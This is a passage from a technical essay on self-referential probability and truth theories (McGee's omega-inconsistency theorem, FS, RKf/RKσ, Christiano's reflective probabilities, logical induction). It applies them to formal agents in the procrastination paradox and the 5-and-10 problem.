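The paper's reply to most of these complaints is that any finite precision is enough, as it is for programmers who work with floating-point numbers.

This reply is convincing for individual values. In the usual floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a sensible program tests whether the result is within a small tolerance of 0.3. ℙ handles the corresponding test correctly. It assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(W) is within a billionth of 0.3, and leaves open only which side of 0.3 P(W) is on. This is enough for anyone who needs finitely many probabilities, each to a fixed number of digits.

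The comparison fails for general statements. Programmers can work with inexact numbers because they have general bounds on the errors. Standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, keeps the relative rounding error of an addition or multiplication below about one part in nine quadrillion, unless the result is too large or too small for the format. This bound covers every such operation, and a programmer can use it in a proof that the program works. The matching statement about P is that, for every sentence, P describes its own value correctly to within ε. ℙ assigns probability 1 to each instance, but Christiano's sketch suggests that the general bound is unattainable for a fixed ε. If the bound must hold for every ε, any ℙ that assigns probability 1 to P's coherence assigns probability 0 to the bound.

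If ℙ assigns probability 1 to P's coherence, it assigns probability 0 to inner reflection, even though inner reflection is true of ℙ. Adding digits to the values of P wouldn't correct this error.

The 2013 paper's closing passage, which Soares quotes, calls Tarski's theorem "in some sense an artifact of the infinite precision" that complete certainty requires. V is a problem for this explanation because it doesn't depend on infinitesimal differences. V is false on its intended reading whether P(V) is exactly 1 or infinitesimally less, and the contradiction would return if the language could express that reading. A defender could answer that "for some standard n" combines infinitely many comparisons in one sentence, which is another form of infinite precision. That seems to me a fair description of V, but approximate reflection also combines infinitely many comparisons, since it covers every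 rational interval around ℙ(φ).

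## How does this compare with omega-inconsistent theories of truth and probability?

Logicians had found omega-inconsistent theories of truth long before 2013. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) defines an axiomatic theory of truth as one that treats "is true" as an undefined predicate and describes it by axioms and rules. By Tarski's theorem, no consistent theory of this kind in classical logic can prove "φ is true if and only if φ" for every φ. Vann McGee proved in *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985) that much weaker conditions are enough to make a theory omega-inconsistent.

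### McGee's theorem

We write Tr(φ) for "φ is true", since T already stands for the base theory. Take a theory that contains basic arithmetic and meets four conditions, for all sentences φ and ψ and every property F that the language can express:

- necessitation: if the theory proves φ, it also proves Tr(φ);
- distribution: the theory proves that if Tr(φ → ψ) and Tr(φ), then Tr(ψ);
- consistency: the theory proves that if Tr(¬φ), then not Tr(φ);
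- the universal step: the theory proves that if F(n) is true for every n, then "every n has F" is true.

For a sentence M, let M₀ be M itself, M₁ the sentence "M₀ is true", M₂ the sentence "M₁ is true", and so on. A computable function takes n to the code of Mₙ, so the language can talk about all these sentences at once. The diagonal lemma then gives an M equivalent to

for some n, Mₙ is not true.

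The theory proves M by contradiction. If M is false, then Mₙ is true for every n. In particular, M₀ is true, and M₀ is M. Each Mₙ₊₁ is also true, and Mₙ₊₁ is the sentence "Mₙ is true". So every instance of the generalisation "for every n, Mₙ is true" is true, and by the universal step the generalisation is true as well. The theory proves that the generalisation implies ¬M, so by necessitation and distribution ¬M is true. By consistency, M is then not true, which contradicts the truth of M₀.

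So the theory proves that, for some n, Mₙ is not true. But applying necessitation to M once gives "M₀ is true", applying it again gives "M₁ is true", and so on. For each standard n, the theory therefore proves that Mₙ is true, so it is omega-inconsistent.

McGee's proof splits its assumption about every n into the first case and all the rest. In 2025 Fjellstad, in *A multiplicative ingredient for ω-inconsistency*, isolated this step as the principle that if everything has F, then 0 has F and every successor has F. The two parts don't overlap, so the principle can hold even in logics that forbid using a premise twice, which some logicians adopt to block the liar. Fjellstad compares the reasoning to Hilbert's hotel, which has infinitely many rooms and can take another guest even when it is full. In McGee's proof, we take M₀ off the list and the remaining sentences still supply every instance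 of the generalisation. A 2013 theorem by Andrew Bacon extends omega-inconsistency to non-classical theories where φ and Tr(φ) are interchangeable, including one whose logic uses all real numbers from 0 to 1 as truth values. Fjellstad shows that the conditions of a version of Bacon's theorem imply the same principle for the paradoxical formula.

McGee's result is also linked to Löb's theorem. Call φ ω-true if φ, "φ is true", "'φ is true' is true" and so on are all true. M is then equivalent to the claim that M is not ω-true, much as Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the claim that it is unprovable. *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (Stern, 2018) adds the ω-rule, which lets us infer "every n has F" from the infinitely many premises F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. With this rule, ω-truth has the three properties of provability that Löb's theorem needs. So if the extended theory proves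 "if φ is ω-true, then φ", it proves φ. Let φ be 0 = 1. The consistency condition implies that φ is not ω-true, so the extended theory proves the conditional and therefore proves 0 = 1. Ordinary proofs are finite and can't use the ω-rule, so the original theory can still be consistent.

### The Friedman-Sheard theory

The standard example is a theory that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard introduced in 1987, now known as FS. The version in Barrio and Da Re's *Truth without Standard Models* adds axioms for truth to PA and extends induction to formulas that contain Tr. Under these axioms, ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not, a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are, and "every n has F" is true exactly when F(n) is true for every n. FS also has necessitation and the converse rule, which lets us infer φ from a proof of Tr(φ). FS therefore meets all four of McGee's conditions, so it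 is omega-inconsistent.

Yet FS is consistent, and everything it proves about ordinary numbers is true. Volker Halbach showed this using the stages of the revision theory, where stage 0 is the standard model of PA with Tr applying to nothing. The axioms hold from stage 1 because truth in a model commutes with the connectives and quantifiers, as the axioms require. Each use of a rule may require another stage. *Notes on ω-Inconsistent Theories of Truth in Second-Order Languages* (Barrio and Picollo 2013) proves, for a stronger version of FS, that stage n satisfies everything provable with at most n − 1 uses of each rule, whatever Tr applied to at stage 0. Proofs are finite, so every theorem holds from some stage onwards, and every stage has the standard numbers.

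At stage k, the first untrue sentence is Mₖ. At stage 5, for example, M₀ to M₄ are true and M₅ is not. M therefore holds at every stage, but the number that makes it hold keeps growing. If we combine the stages into an ultrapower, as we did earlier for approximations to ℙ, we get a model of FS where this number is infinitely large. G behaved similarly under the frequency rule, except that the gap between P(G) and 1 shrank from stage to stage.

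### From truth to probability 1

McGee's proof applies to any predicate that meets his conditions, not only truth. An earlier paper, Fjellstad's *ω-Inconsistency without Cuts and Nonstandard Models*, identifies McGee's conditions with the standard quantified logic of obligation, where "it ought to be that" replaces "it is true that". To get a version about probability, we replace Tr(φ) with P(φ) = 1. Distribution and consistency then follow from the coherence of P, and necessitation becomes the rule for probability 1 introduced above.

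The universal step is the only condition that needs more than coherence. It follows if the theory contains numeral additivity, here as an axiom about P. Suppose P(F(n)) = 1 for every n. Then "n lacks F" has probability 0 for every n, and by induction so does "at least one of 0 to n lacks F". The limit of these probabilities is 0, so by numeral additivity "some n lacks F" has probability 0, and therefore "every n has F" has probability 1.

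The sentence M becomes a sentence R equivalent to "for some n, P(Rₙ) < 1", where R₀ is R and Rₙ₊₁ is the sentence P(Rₙ) = 1. The theory proves R by McGee's argument. By repeated necessitation it also proves P(R₀) = 1, P(R₁) = 1, P(R₂) = 1 and so on.

### RKf and RKσ

*Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) compares a theory without numeral additivity, RKf ("Reflexive Kolmogorov Finite"), with one that has it, RKσ. RKf is the minimal theory with necessitation from the previous section. Its axioms place every probability between 0 and 1, include the usual rules for "not" and "or", and give probability 1 to a sentence without P exactly when that sentence holds. RKσ adds numeral additivity and uses real numbers instead of rationals because it needs limits.

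They call the extra axiom σ-additivity, another name for countable additivity. The axiom is the condition that ℙ violates for G, not the countable additivity of the lottery behind ℙ.

RKσ is omega-inconsistent because of R, but we can use the stages for FS to show that it is consistent. At each stage after the first, let P be 1 for the sentences that held at the previous stage and 0 for the others. These stages use only standard numbers, so if some number has F, then one of 0 to n has F once n is large enough, and numeral additivity holds. Using only standard numbers also ensures that the mathematical sentences RKσ proves, those without P, are all true.

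Cieśliński and colleagues show how to translate FS, which proves that PA is consistent, into RKσ. RKσ is at least as strong in arithmetic as ramified analysis up to level ω, a theory where sets of numbers come in levels and a set's definition may refer only to lower levels. In FS, most of this strength comes from the universal step. RKf has no counterpart to this step and proves no mathematical sentence that its background theory of rational numbers doesn't already prove.

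RKf also has a standard model, so it is omega-consistent. Cieśliński and colleagues conclude that RKf "can be trusted" and is suitable for studying disputed principles about probability. They reject RKσ for this purpose because they consider its omega-inconsistency "almost as bad as full inconsistency". They add that philosophers of probability, from Bruno de Finetti onwards, have often doubted countable additivity.

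The theory they trust contradicts three of the four introspection principles in the previous section's table, as well as van Fraassen's principle about one's current probabilities. His original principle was about later probabilities: your probability for φ today, given that your probability for φ tomorrow will be a, should be a. Let P be today's probabilities, let P′ be tomorrow's, and let Y be a sentence equivalent to P′(Y) < 1. If P′(Y) = 1 had positive probability today, the principle would require Y to have probability 1 given P′(Y) = 1. But Y is false whenever P′(Y) = 1, so P′(Y) = 1 has probability 0 today, and P(Y) = 1.

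Suppose your probabilities won't change, so that P = P′. Then P′(Y) = 1 as well. This proves that P = P′ implies P′(Y) = 1, so by necessitation you are certain of the implication. Cieśliński and colleagues infer that someone whose probabilities stay the same overnight can't be certain that they will. The argument also supports a stronger conclusion. P = P′ can't be more probable than P′(Y) = 1, which has probability 0, so anyone who accepts the principle and RKf's axioms must be certain that some probability will change by tomorrow, even if no new evidence is coming.

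### Omega-inconsistent certainties in a standard model

RKf is omega-consistent, but this concerns only the sentences it proves. The set of sentences with P = 1 can still be omega-inconsistent, as it is in the standard model that Cieśliński and colleagues construct.

Their construction starts with the stages for FS and collects every sentence that holds from some stage onwards. It then extends this collection to a complete consistent theory and sets P to 1 for the sentences in that theory and 0 for all others. R holds at every stage, and Rₙ holds from stage n onwards, so P(R) = 1 and P(Rₙ) = 1 for every standard n. The model is standard, so it has no other numbers that could make R true, and R is therefore false even though P(R) = 1. The sentences with P = 1 include R and "P(Rₙ) = 1" for each standard n, so they form an omega-inconsistent theory. Similarly, we saw that G is false and P(G)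 = 1 in the standard model where P is ℙ.

But RKf doesn't require this. We can revise the model again by setting P to 1 for exactly the sentences that hold in the old model. Every theorem of RKf holds in the old model, so every theorem has probability 1 in the new one, and the new model satisfies RKf too. The sentences with P = 1 are the truths of a standard model, so they are omega-consistent and P has numeral additivity.

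Numeral additivity can be true alongside RKf in a standard model. The trouble in RKσ comes from making it an axiom, because necessitation then applies to its consequences, including R. In the revised model, R is true, as McGee's argument requires, but P(R) = 0.

### Why the 2013 construction is omega-inconsistent for a different reason

Necessitation fails for the sentences that ℙ assigns probability 1, since ℙ assigns probability 1 to G but probability 0 to P(G) = 1. Approximate reflection gives only a weakened rule: if ℙ assigns probability 1 to φ, it also assigns probability 1 to P(φ) > 1 − 1/n for each standard n. McGee's theorem therefore doesn't apply to ℙ, and the omega-inconsistency must have another source.

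The certainties of ℙ can meet his other three conditions, including the universal step. Let U be the set of sentences that hold in every standard model where P is a coherent assignment with numeral additivity. The fixed-point proof works with U as the base theory if U is consistent with the interval statements for each coherent assignment A that is certain of U. By compactness, we need to check only finitely many interval statements at a time, about some sentences φ₁ to φₖ. If A gives positive probability to a combination of truth values for these sentences, that combination must occur in one of the standard models used to define U, because otherwise its negation would be in U and A would give it probability 0. We choose one such model for each of these combinations and weight the models by A's probabilities. The resulting mixture is coherent, has numeral additivity, and gives φ₁ to φₖ the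 same probabilities as A. If we interpret P as this mixture, all of U and the chosen interval statements hold.

Some ℙ therefore satisfies approximate reflection and assigns probability 1 to the claim that P has numeral additivity, although ℙ itself violates numeral additivity for G. RKσ contains the same claim about P, and exact necessitation makes it harmful there. In the 2013 construction the claim is harmless, but approximate reflection prevents ℙ itself from having numeral additivity.

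| | RKf | RKσ | Certainties of ℙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| If φ belongs to the theory, so does P(φ) = 1 | Always | Always | Not for G |
| P has numeral additivity | Not settled | An axiom | Can be included |
| Omega-consistent? | Yes | No | No |
| Sentence behind the omega-inconsistency | None | R | G |

G and R are not interchangeable. G alternates between true and false from one stage to the next, so RKσ proves neither G nor its negation. ℙ does give R probability 1, since if ℙ(R) were below 1, ℙ would be certain that P(R) < 1 and so certain of R. But R need not cause trouble for ℙ, because approximate reflection does not rule out ℙ being certain that P(R₀) < 1, or that P(R₁) < 1, and then an ordinary number makes R true.

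The errors also differ in kind. In the models drawn from ℙ, the probability P assigns to G, an ordinary finite sentence, is wrong by only an infinitesimal. In the ultrapower of the stages for RKσ, P assigns exactly 1 to every Rₙ with finite n. The first Rₙ without probability 1 has an infinitely large n, and its probability is 0.

### Can we live with an omega-inconsistent theory of truth?

Before his name appeared on the paper that rejects RKσ, Leitgeb had listed eight requirements for a theory of truth in *What Theories of Truth Should be Like (but Cannot be)* (2007). One is that the theory should allow standard interpretations. We use "true" to talk about sentences, which are finite strings of signs, and a theory that excludes this reading can't be about the things we built it for. As he puts it, a theory should not "mess up its intended ontological commitments".

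McGee's theorem shows that this requirement conflicts with others on the list. If one truth predicate applies to all sentences, including those that contain it, a theory can't combine classical logic both inside and outside "is true", a truth predicate that commutes with the connectives and quantifiers, and standard interpretations. FS gives up standard interpretations. Leitgeb lists theories that give up one of the other requirements instead, and leaves open how to rank the requirements.

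Barrio and Da Re argue that FS gave up the wrong one. Adding truth to PA should bring us closer to the intended model, and in one way FS does this. It proves that PA is consistent, so it excludes the nonstandard models where PA is inconsistent. But it also excludes the standard model. In every model of FS, the first untrue Mₙ has an infinitely large n. The negation of that Mₙ is then true, so "is true" applies to something that isn't a sentence anyone could write down, even by writing one sign after another for an infinite time. The predicate "is a sentence" also applies to such things.

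The case against FS is stronger in second-order arithmetic, which has quantifiers over all sets of numbers. Richard Dedekind proved that its only models are copies of the standard one. Barrio and Picollo point out that second-order FS therefore has no models, although it is consistent and proves only true sentences of arithmetic. By the same reasoning, if the base theory were second-order arithmetic, ℙ's certainties about G would have no model either, unless the set quantifiers ranged over only some of the sets. Barrio and Picollo regard this restricted reading as first-order logic with two sorts of object. The 2013 construction therefore depends on nonstandard models that are available only because its language is first-order.

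Defenders of FS rely on its record in arithmetic. Sheard, whom Barrio and Da Re quote, wrote that omega-inconsistency "does not present a significant impediment to the effective use of those theories". Halbach and Horsten thought the damage was confined to self-referential sentences about truth, where our intuitions "are pretty much of no use anyway". The stages support part of this defence, because any finite number of theorems of FS hold together at some stage, where the numbers are standard and "is true" has a definite meaning. So a mathematician who uses FS to prove something about numbers will never get a false result. But no single standard interpretation makes all the theorems true together.

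But the problem extends beyond sentences like M. FS also refutes the claim that all its theorems are true, although it proves Tr(φ) for each theorem φ. FS can prove that it proves M, and that whenever it proves Mₙ it also proves Mₙ₊₁. By induction, FS proves that Mₙ is provable in FS for every n. If everything provable were true, Mₙ would be true for every n, which contradicts M. Barrio and Da Re think supporters of FS must either accept this refutation and call their own theory unsound, or reject it and admit that the theory proves a falsehood.

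The argument also applies to RKσ, which refutes the claim that everything it proves has probability 1. Similarly, the previous section showed that if ℙ assigns probability 1 to the coherence of P, it assigns probability 0 to inner reflection, even though inner reflection is true of ℙ. In all three cases, the general statement that is refuted or assigned probability 0 is one that a user of the system would want to rely on, and it isn't self-referential in the way that M, R and G are.

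Shunsuke Yatabe defends omega-inconsistency more directly by connecting it with co-induction, a method computer scientists use to define infinite objects such as endless streams of data. A co-inductive definition describes an object by its first element and the rest, which is an object of the same kind. Yatabe shows that the paradoxical sentences have co-inductive definitions and argues that rejecting omega-inconsistent theories would mean rejecting co-induction too. Barrio and Da Re answer with a truth-teller, a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is true, that it is true that it is true, and so on without end. This sentence also has a co-inductive definition, but PA with the sentence added still has standard models. Co-induction alone therefore doesn't cause omega-inconsistency, so one can accept co-induction and still reject FS.

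A theory can also be omega-inconsistent and keep the standard model by being inconsistent. Da Ré (2018), in *Inconsistency, Paraconsistency and ω-Inconsistency*, discusses two theories of truth that prove both the liar and its negation, in logics where this doesn't make every sentence provable. Both are omega-inconsistent, and both have models with only the standard numbers, so the objection about intended models doesn't apply to them. ℙ can't avoid the objection this way, because a coherent assignment can't give probability 1 to both a sentence and its negation.

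ℙ has a different advantage over FS and RKσ. Someone who adopts FS asserts all its theorems, including M. Someone who uses the 2013 construction can assert the base theory and the reflection axioms, which have a standard model when P is interpreted as ℙ, without asserting everything that ℙ is certain of. This description of ℙ meets Leitgeb's requirement, though ℙ's own certainties do not. That is a good answer for a logician studying ℙ from outside, but not for a reasoner whose beliefs are given by ℙ, because that reasoner also believes G.

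## Can the defect mislead an agent that reasons with such probabilities?

A false belief about an infinitesimal harms an agent only if one of the agent's decisions depends on that belief. MIRI's researchers came across such a decision while studying agents that build their own successors. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step.

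The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can safely wait. It reasons like this at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

### Why trust makes every agent wait

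We can treat the agent at each step as a separate agent, which gives an infinite sequence of agents. Agent n reasons with a theory Tₙ that includes PA. Let Press(n) be the sentence "agent n presses the button", and let Later(n) be "some agent after n presses the button". Agent n spends a limited time looking for a proof of Later(n) in Tₙ, and presses the button only if it finds none.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose each agent trusts the next, in the sense that for every sentence φ, Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". Then T₁ proves Later(1) as follows:

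- Agent 2 either presses the button or finds a proof of Later(2) in T₂.
- If it presses, Later(1) is true.
- If it finds a proof, then Later(2) is true, because T₂ is sound. An agent after agent 2 is also after agent 1, so Later(1) is true.

Agent 1 finds this short proof and waits. Each later agent finds the same proof, with the numbers one higher than in the previous agent's version, and also waits. Nobody presses the button, so every agent has proved a false sentence.

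Löb's theorem rules out a single consistent theory for all the agents, but it allows an endless sequence of different ones. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with a sequence of consistent but unsound theories, each of which proves the next one sound.

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that in any infinite sequence of theories extending PA, if each theory proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. Yudkowsky wrote up the theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox*, which MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists among the results of a workshop that December.

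The line of agents gives a proof of the theorem, at least when a single program can list the axioms of all the theories. Agent 1 searches for a limited time, finds its proof and waits. This computation is finite, so PA can go through it step by step and prove that agent 1 doesn't press the button. PA can do the same for every other standard agent. T₁ therefore refutes Press(n) for each standard n, but it also proves that some agent presses the button. This makes T₁ omega-inconsistent, and the same is true of every other theory in the sequence.

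In a model of T₁, the promised press happens, but only at an infinitely late step that no agent in the actual line reaches.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) remarks that two earlier constructions of infinite sequences of trusting agents have "a nonstandard flavor". The paper's alternative introduces names κ₀, κ₁, κ₂, … with the axioms κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. If these names stand for natural numbers, κ₀ is larger than every standard number, because the countdown from it never ends.

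### What weaker trust allows

Sound theories don't lead to the paradox. Suppose every Tₙ is sound but only finitely many agents press the button. Any agent after the last press has waited, so it has proved that a later press will come, which is false. That contradicts soundness, so infinitely many agents press the button. For example, if all the agents use the standard axioms of set theory, they can't prove their own theory sound, and the argument for waiting fails. Fallenstein and Soares say that set theory solves the paradox through this lack of trust.

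The agents can still have some trust in each other. Fallenstein defines Tₙ as PA plus one axiom: if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If set theory is consistent, PA proves for each standard n that n codes no such proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. All these theories are then also sound.

Consistency is enough for goals like "the world is never destroyed", provided that a computer could calculate what happens up to any given time. If the statement were false, the destruction would happen at some ordinary time, and Tₙ₊₁ could refute it by calculating up to that time. A consistent Tₙ₊₁ therefore can't prove the statement unless it is true. But no finite calculation can refute "someone presses the button at some time", so a consistent theory can prove it even if nobody ever presses the button.

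### The paradox with probabilities

Fallenstein and Soares report that Christiano's probabilistic system has the paradox "in almost the same form", citing Fallenstein's 2014 paper *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*. A short argument from approximate reflection shows the problem.

Suppose each agent presses the button if and only if its probability for a later press is below 1. In the formal language, this makes Press(n) equivalent to P(Later(n)) < 1. The diagonal lemma provides sentences Press(n) that satisfy this equivalence.

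Suppose ℙ(Later(n)) were below 1. Later(n + 1) implies Later(n), so ℙ(Later(n + 1)) would also be below 1. By approximate reflection, ℙ would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(Later(n + 1)) < 1, and therefore to the statement that agent n + 1 presses the button. But then ℙ(Later(n)) would be 1, contradicting the assumption. So ℙ(Later(n)) = 1 for every n.

Agents that act on ℙ therefore never press the button, and each is certain that a later agent will. The agents all use the same ℙ here, so this doesn't require them to have different theories.

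Approximate reflection doesn't determine when the button is pressed under ℙ. ℙ may assign probability 1 to Press(n) for every standard n, because it assigns probability 1 to P(Later(n)) being infinitesimally below 1. Or it may assign probability 0 to Press(n) for every standard n, in which case the press comes at an infinitely late step, as in the version with proofs.

If the base theory has no axioms about P, we can use the fixed-point proof to get an ℙ with either expectation. For the first, we consider only assignments that are certain of P(Later(n)) < 1 for each standard n. For the second, we consider only those that are certain of both P(Later(n)) = 1 and Later(n) for each standard n. The proof still works if any finite number of these sentences can be true together with any finite number of the interval statements. To meet this condition in the first case, we let P(Later(n)) fall short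 of 1 by a small enough amount. In the second, we let it be exactly 1 for the finitely many agents in question and slightly below 1 for one much later agent, who then presses the button.

The first possibility shows that an infinitesimal error can lead to an error about something we can observe. ℙ assigns probability 1 to agent 5 pressing the button, but agent 5 doesn't press it. This happens because the rule depends on whether a probability is exactly 1, so a natural next step is to try a rule less sensitive to small differences in probability.

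Suppose each agent presses the button if its probability for a later press is below 0.99. The same argument shows that ℙ(Later(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n, so again nobody presses. If ℙ(Later(n)) is above 0.99 for every n, then ℙ assigns probability 1 to each standard agent waiting. In at least 99% of the models, by weight, the button is then pressed, but only at infinitely late steps. The comparison with floating-point numbers does not resolve this problem, because an agent that knew ℙ(Later(n)) only to the nearest thousandth could still make the mistake.

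### Deadlines and discounting

The paradox arises only with an endless future and a goal that has no deadline. If the line stops at agent 1,000, then ℙ(Later(1,000)) is 0 and agent 1,000 presses the button, so the agents before it can rightly leave the job to it. A deadline has the same effect as a last agent.

One can therefore object that the example is too artificial to matter, since many decision methods break down when an agent can postpone a choice forever. I think this is a fair reason not to expect a real machine to fail in exactly this way. But a person sees at once that waiting forever won't get the job done. If a formal account of reasoning doesn't capture this, we have less reason to trust it in cases that are harder to check.

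Discounting removes the problem without setting a deadline. Suppose pressing the button at step t is worth 2⁻ᵗ and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing now is then worth at least twice as much as leaving it to a later agent, so agent 1 presses the button whatever it believes about the other agents. A press at an infinitely late step is worth only an infinitesimal amount.

Waiting can be worthwhile at first. As long as the value of a press is positive and eventually falls towards 0, there is a last step at which it is highest. If nobody has pressed the button before then, the agent at that step should press it, because any later press is worth less. If the base theory proves that later presses are worth less, ℙ is certain of it, and no false belief about later agents can make waiting look better.

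The drawback of discounting is that the distant future counts for very little. With a discount of 1% a year, an event 690 years from now counts for about a thousandth as much as the same event today. Someone who thinks a civilisation that lasts forever is far better than one that dies out after a very long time may not accept such a discount. If an agent doesn't care when the button-press comes, discounting also changes its goal.

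Fallenstein and Soares also use discounting to extend trust between agents that rely on proofs. They want an agent to accept a successor's proof that a new plan is worth at least as much as the default plan. If the discount weights have a finite sum, this comparison is equivalent to a statement about finite periods: for all r and s, the value of the new plan up to step r, plus the most that all later steps could add, is at least the value of the default plan up to step s.

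If this statement is false, some particular r and s are a counterexample, and a finite calculation can find them when the values and weights are computable rational numbers. So the statement has the same form as "the world is never destroyed", and Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories provides enough trust. Fallenstein and Soares say this leads to a result about safe self-modification, but they omit the details for lack of space.

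That result applies to proofs, not to ℙ. Our calculation shows that discounting gets the button pressed, but a general theorem for probabilistic agents would also have to cover successors that face new choices and learn things their predecessors didn't know. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares called a fully satisfying solution an open problem even for agents that rely on proofs.

### The choice between 5 and 10

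The infinitesimals can also mislead an agent that makes only one choice. The problem first came up for agents that rely on proofs. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) considers an agent that can take 5 or 10. The agent looks for proofs of statements like "if I take this option, I get that much" and chooses the option with the highest proven amount.

If the agent takes 5, the statement "if I take 10, I get 1" is true because its "if" part is false. The agent might prove this statement, conclude that 10 is the worse option, and take 5, which makes the statement true. Vladimir Slepnev constructed an agent that does this even though its theory is sound.

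Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents avoid the problem because they only have to prove that the action they take achieves their goal, and they don't compare it with actions they won't take. But Fallenstein shows that the problem returns if an agent has a default action and departs from it only for something provably better. If the default is to take 10, the agent can prove that doing so would yield 1, and therefore take 5.

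A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found a version with probabilities. Let J be a threshold sentence equivalent to P(J) < 0.1, so ℙ(J) = 0.1. Action A pays 10 if J is false and nothing if J is true, and action B always pays 5. A has an expected payoff of 9, so it looks like the better choice.

Suppose, however, that the agent calculates the expected payoff of each action using P, conditional on taking that action. Let δ be a positive infinitesimal, and consider the following probabilities. (The figure 0.6 is only an example. The commenter needed a conditional probability above one half.)

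| | Under ℙ | Under P |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent takes A | 0 | δ |
| Probability that it takes A and J is true | 0 | 0.6δ |
| Probability of J, given that it takes A | Undefined | 0.6 |
| Expected payoff, given that it takes A | Undefined | 4 |
| Expected payoff, given that it takes B | 5 | 5 |

The agent compares 4 with 5 and takes B. ℙ therefore assigns probability 1 to the agent taking B and probability 0 to it taking A, as the table requires, so the bad choice supports the probabilities that led to it.

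Approximate reflection doesn't prevent this, because it only requires δ and 0.6δ to be within 1/n of 0 for every standard n, which they are. It doesn't restrict the ratio of two infinitesimals, which can be anything from 0 to 1 here. The commenter suspected that an ℙ with these properties exists, and we can confirm this with the fixed-point proof if the base theory has no axioms about P. To do so, we consider only assignments that are certain that P gives A a positive probability and gives "A and J" exactly 0.6 times that probability. Any finite number of interval statements can hold together with these conditions if we make P's probability for A small enough.

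Taking A can justify itself too. If ℙ assigns probability 1 to the agent taking A, then P's conditional probability for J is within an infinitesimal of 0.1, and the expected payoff of A is almost exactly 9. Coherence and approximate reflection allow both outcomes, so something else has to determine which ℙ the agent should use.

J matters because it makes A's payoff uncertain. If A always paid 10, the base theory would prove it. A coherent P that is certain of the base theory would then give A an expected payoff of 10, even conditional on an event with infinitesimal probability.

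The problem is also separate from omega-inconsistency. ℙ assigns high probability to the agent taking B, and the agent does take B. A conditional probability misleads the agent because it conditions on an event so improbable that approximate reflection gives no information about it.

### Possible repairs

A reply in the same thread explained why it is difficult to make the reflection statements hold conditional on A as well. The agent takes whichever action P ranks higher, so in a world where it takes A, P must rank A higher. But P actually ranks B higher, so if we require that world to agree with the actual world about P's ranking, the agent can't take A there.

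Another idea is to ensure that the agent never gives any of its actions probability 0. Under a rule known as playing chicken, the agent takes A whenever P gives A probability 0. If the agent would otherwise reject A, the sentence "the agent takes A" is equivalent to the claim that this same sentence has probability 0. Like Z, it then has a nonzero infinitesimal probability under P, so the rule makes the conditional probability defined but doesn't determine its value.

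An agent could instead take each action at random at least one time in a thousand. Conditional probabilities under P would then have to match those under ℙ to within an infinitesimal. If ℙ also treats the random choice as independent of J, and the agent takes A only when the random choice selects it, the expected payoff of A is about 9. The agent would then prefer A, which removes the bad outcome in the table. But the agent would sometimes have to take actions it knows are bad, which could be harmful.

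The reply suggested a calculation that doesn't condition on the agent's action. The agent treats the payoff as a function of the action and takes the function's expected value under P. For A, this is 10 times the probability that J is false. This product is within an infinitesimal of 9, so the agent takes A. The reply also argued that when several agents choose this way, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own action.

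This solves the example but brings back a familiar problem in decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself has a reason to cooperate, because the copy will make the same choice. If the agent evaluates its own action while holding the copy's action fixed, it ignores that connection and defects.

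## Can self-reference be handled without nonstandard models?

The 2013 construction asks a single fixed assignment to be certain about its own values, and to cover every sentence of the language. Three later constructions each relax one of these demands. Logical induction lets the probabilities change from day to day, reflective oracles answer questions only about the outputs of programs, and Campbell-Moore's semantics leaves some sentences without a precise probability. (RKf has a standard model too, but it contradicts most introspection principles.)

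### Prices that change every day

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 0.6. Traders buy and sell shares while a program slowly lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. Each trader must compute its day-n strategy in time polynomial in n, and the amounts it trades must vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if, given the theorems listed so far, its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains do not. A logical inductor is a sequence of daily prices that no such trader can exploit, and the paper gives an algorithm that computes one.

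Let ℙₙ(φ) be the price of φ on day n, and let Pₙ(φ) be the expression for that price in the formal language. P was a new symbol that each model could interpret differently, but Pₙ abbreviates a description of a finite computation. PA can therefore prove the exact value of Pₙ(φ), so this value is the same in every model. The only difficulty is that the market must set the day-n price before there is time to finish the proof.

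For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that ℙₙ(χₙ) tends to 0.8 as n grows, and that the same holds for any other rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

To see why, suppose the price were 0.7 or less on infinitely many days. On each of those days χₙ is true, so a trader who buys a share gains at least 30 cents once the theorem-lister lists χₙ. If the trader waits for old shares to pay out before buying many new ones, its risk stays limited and its profit grows without bound. If the price were 0.9 or more on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could profit by selling. The same argument works for any other fixed distance from 0.8.

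Without the continuity condition, the argument would rule out every price. A trader could exploit any market by buying one share whenever the price was below 0.8 and selling one otherwise, since this would make money at every price, including 0.8 itself. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between, and the algorithm uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find such prices. Continuity plays the same role here as open intervals do in approximate reflection.

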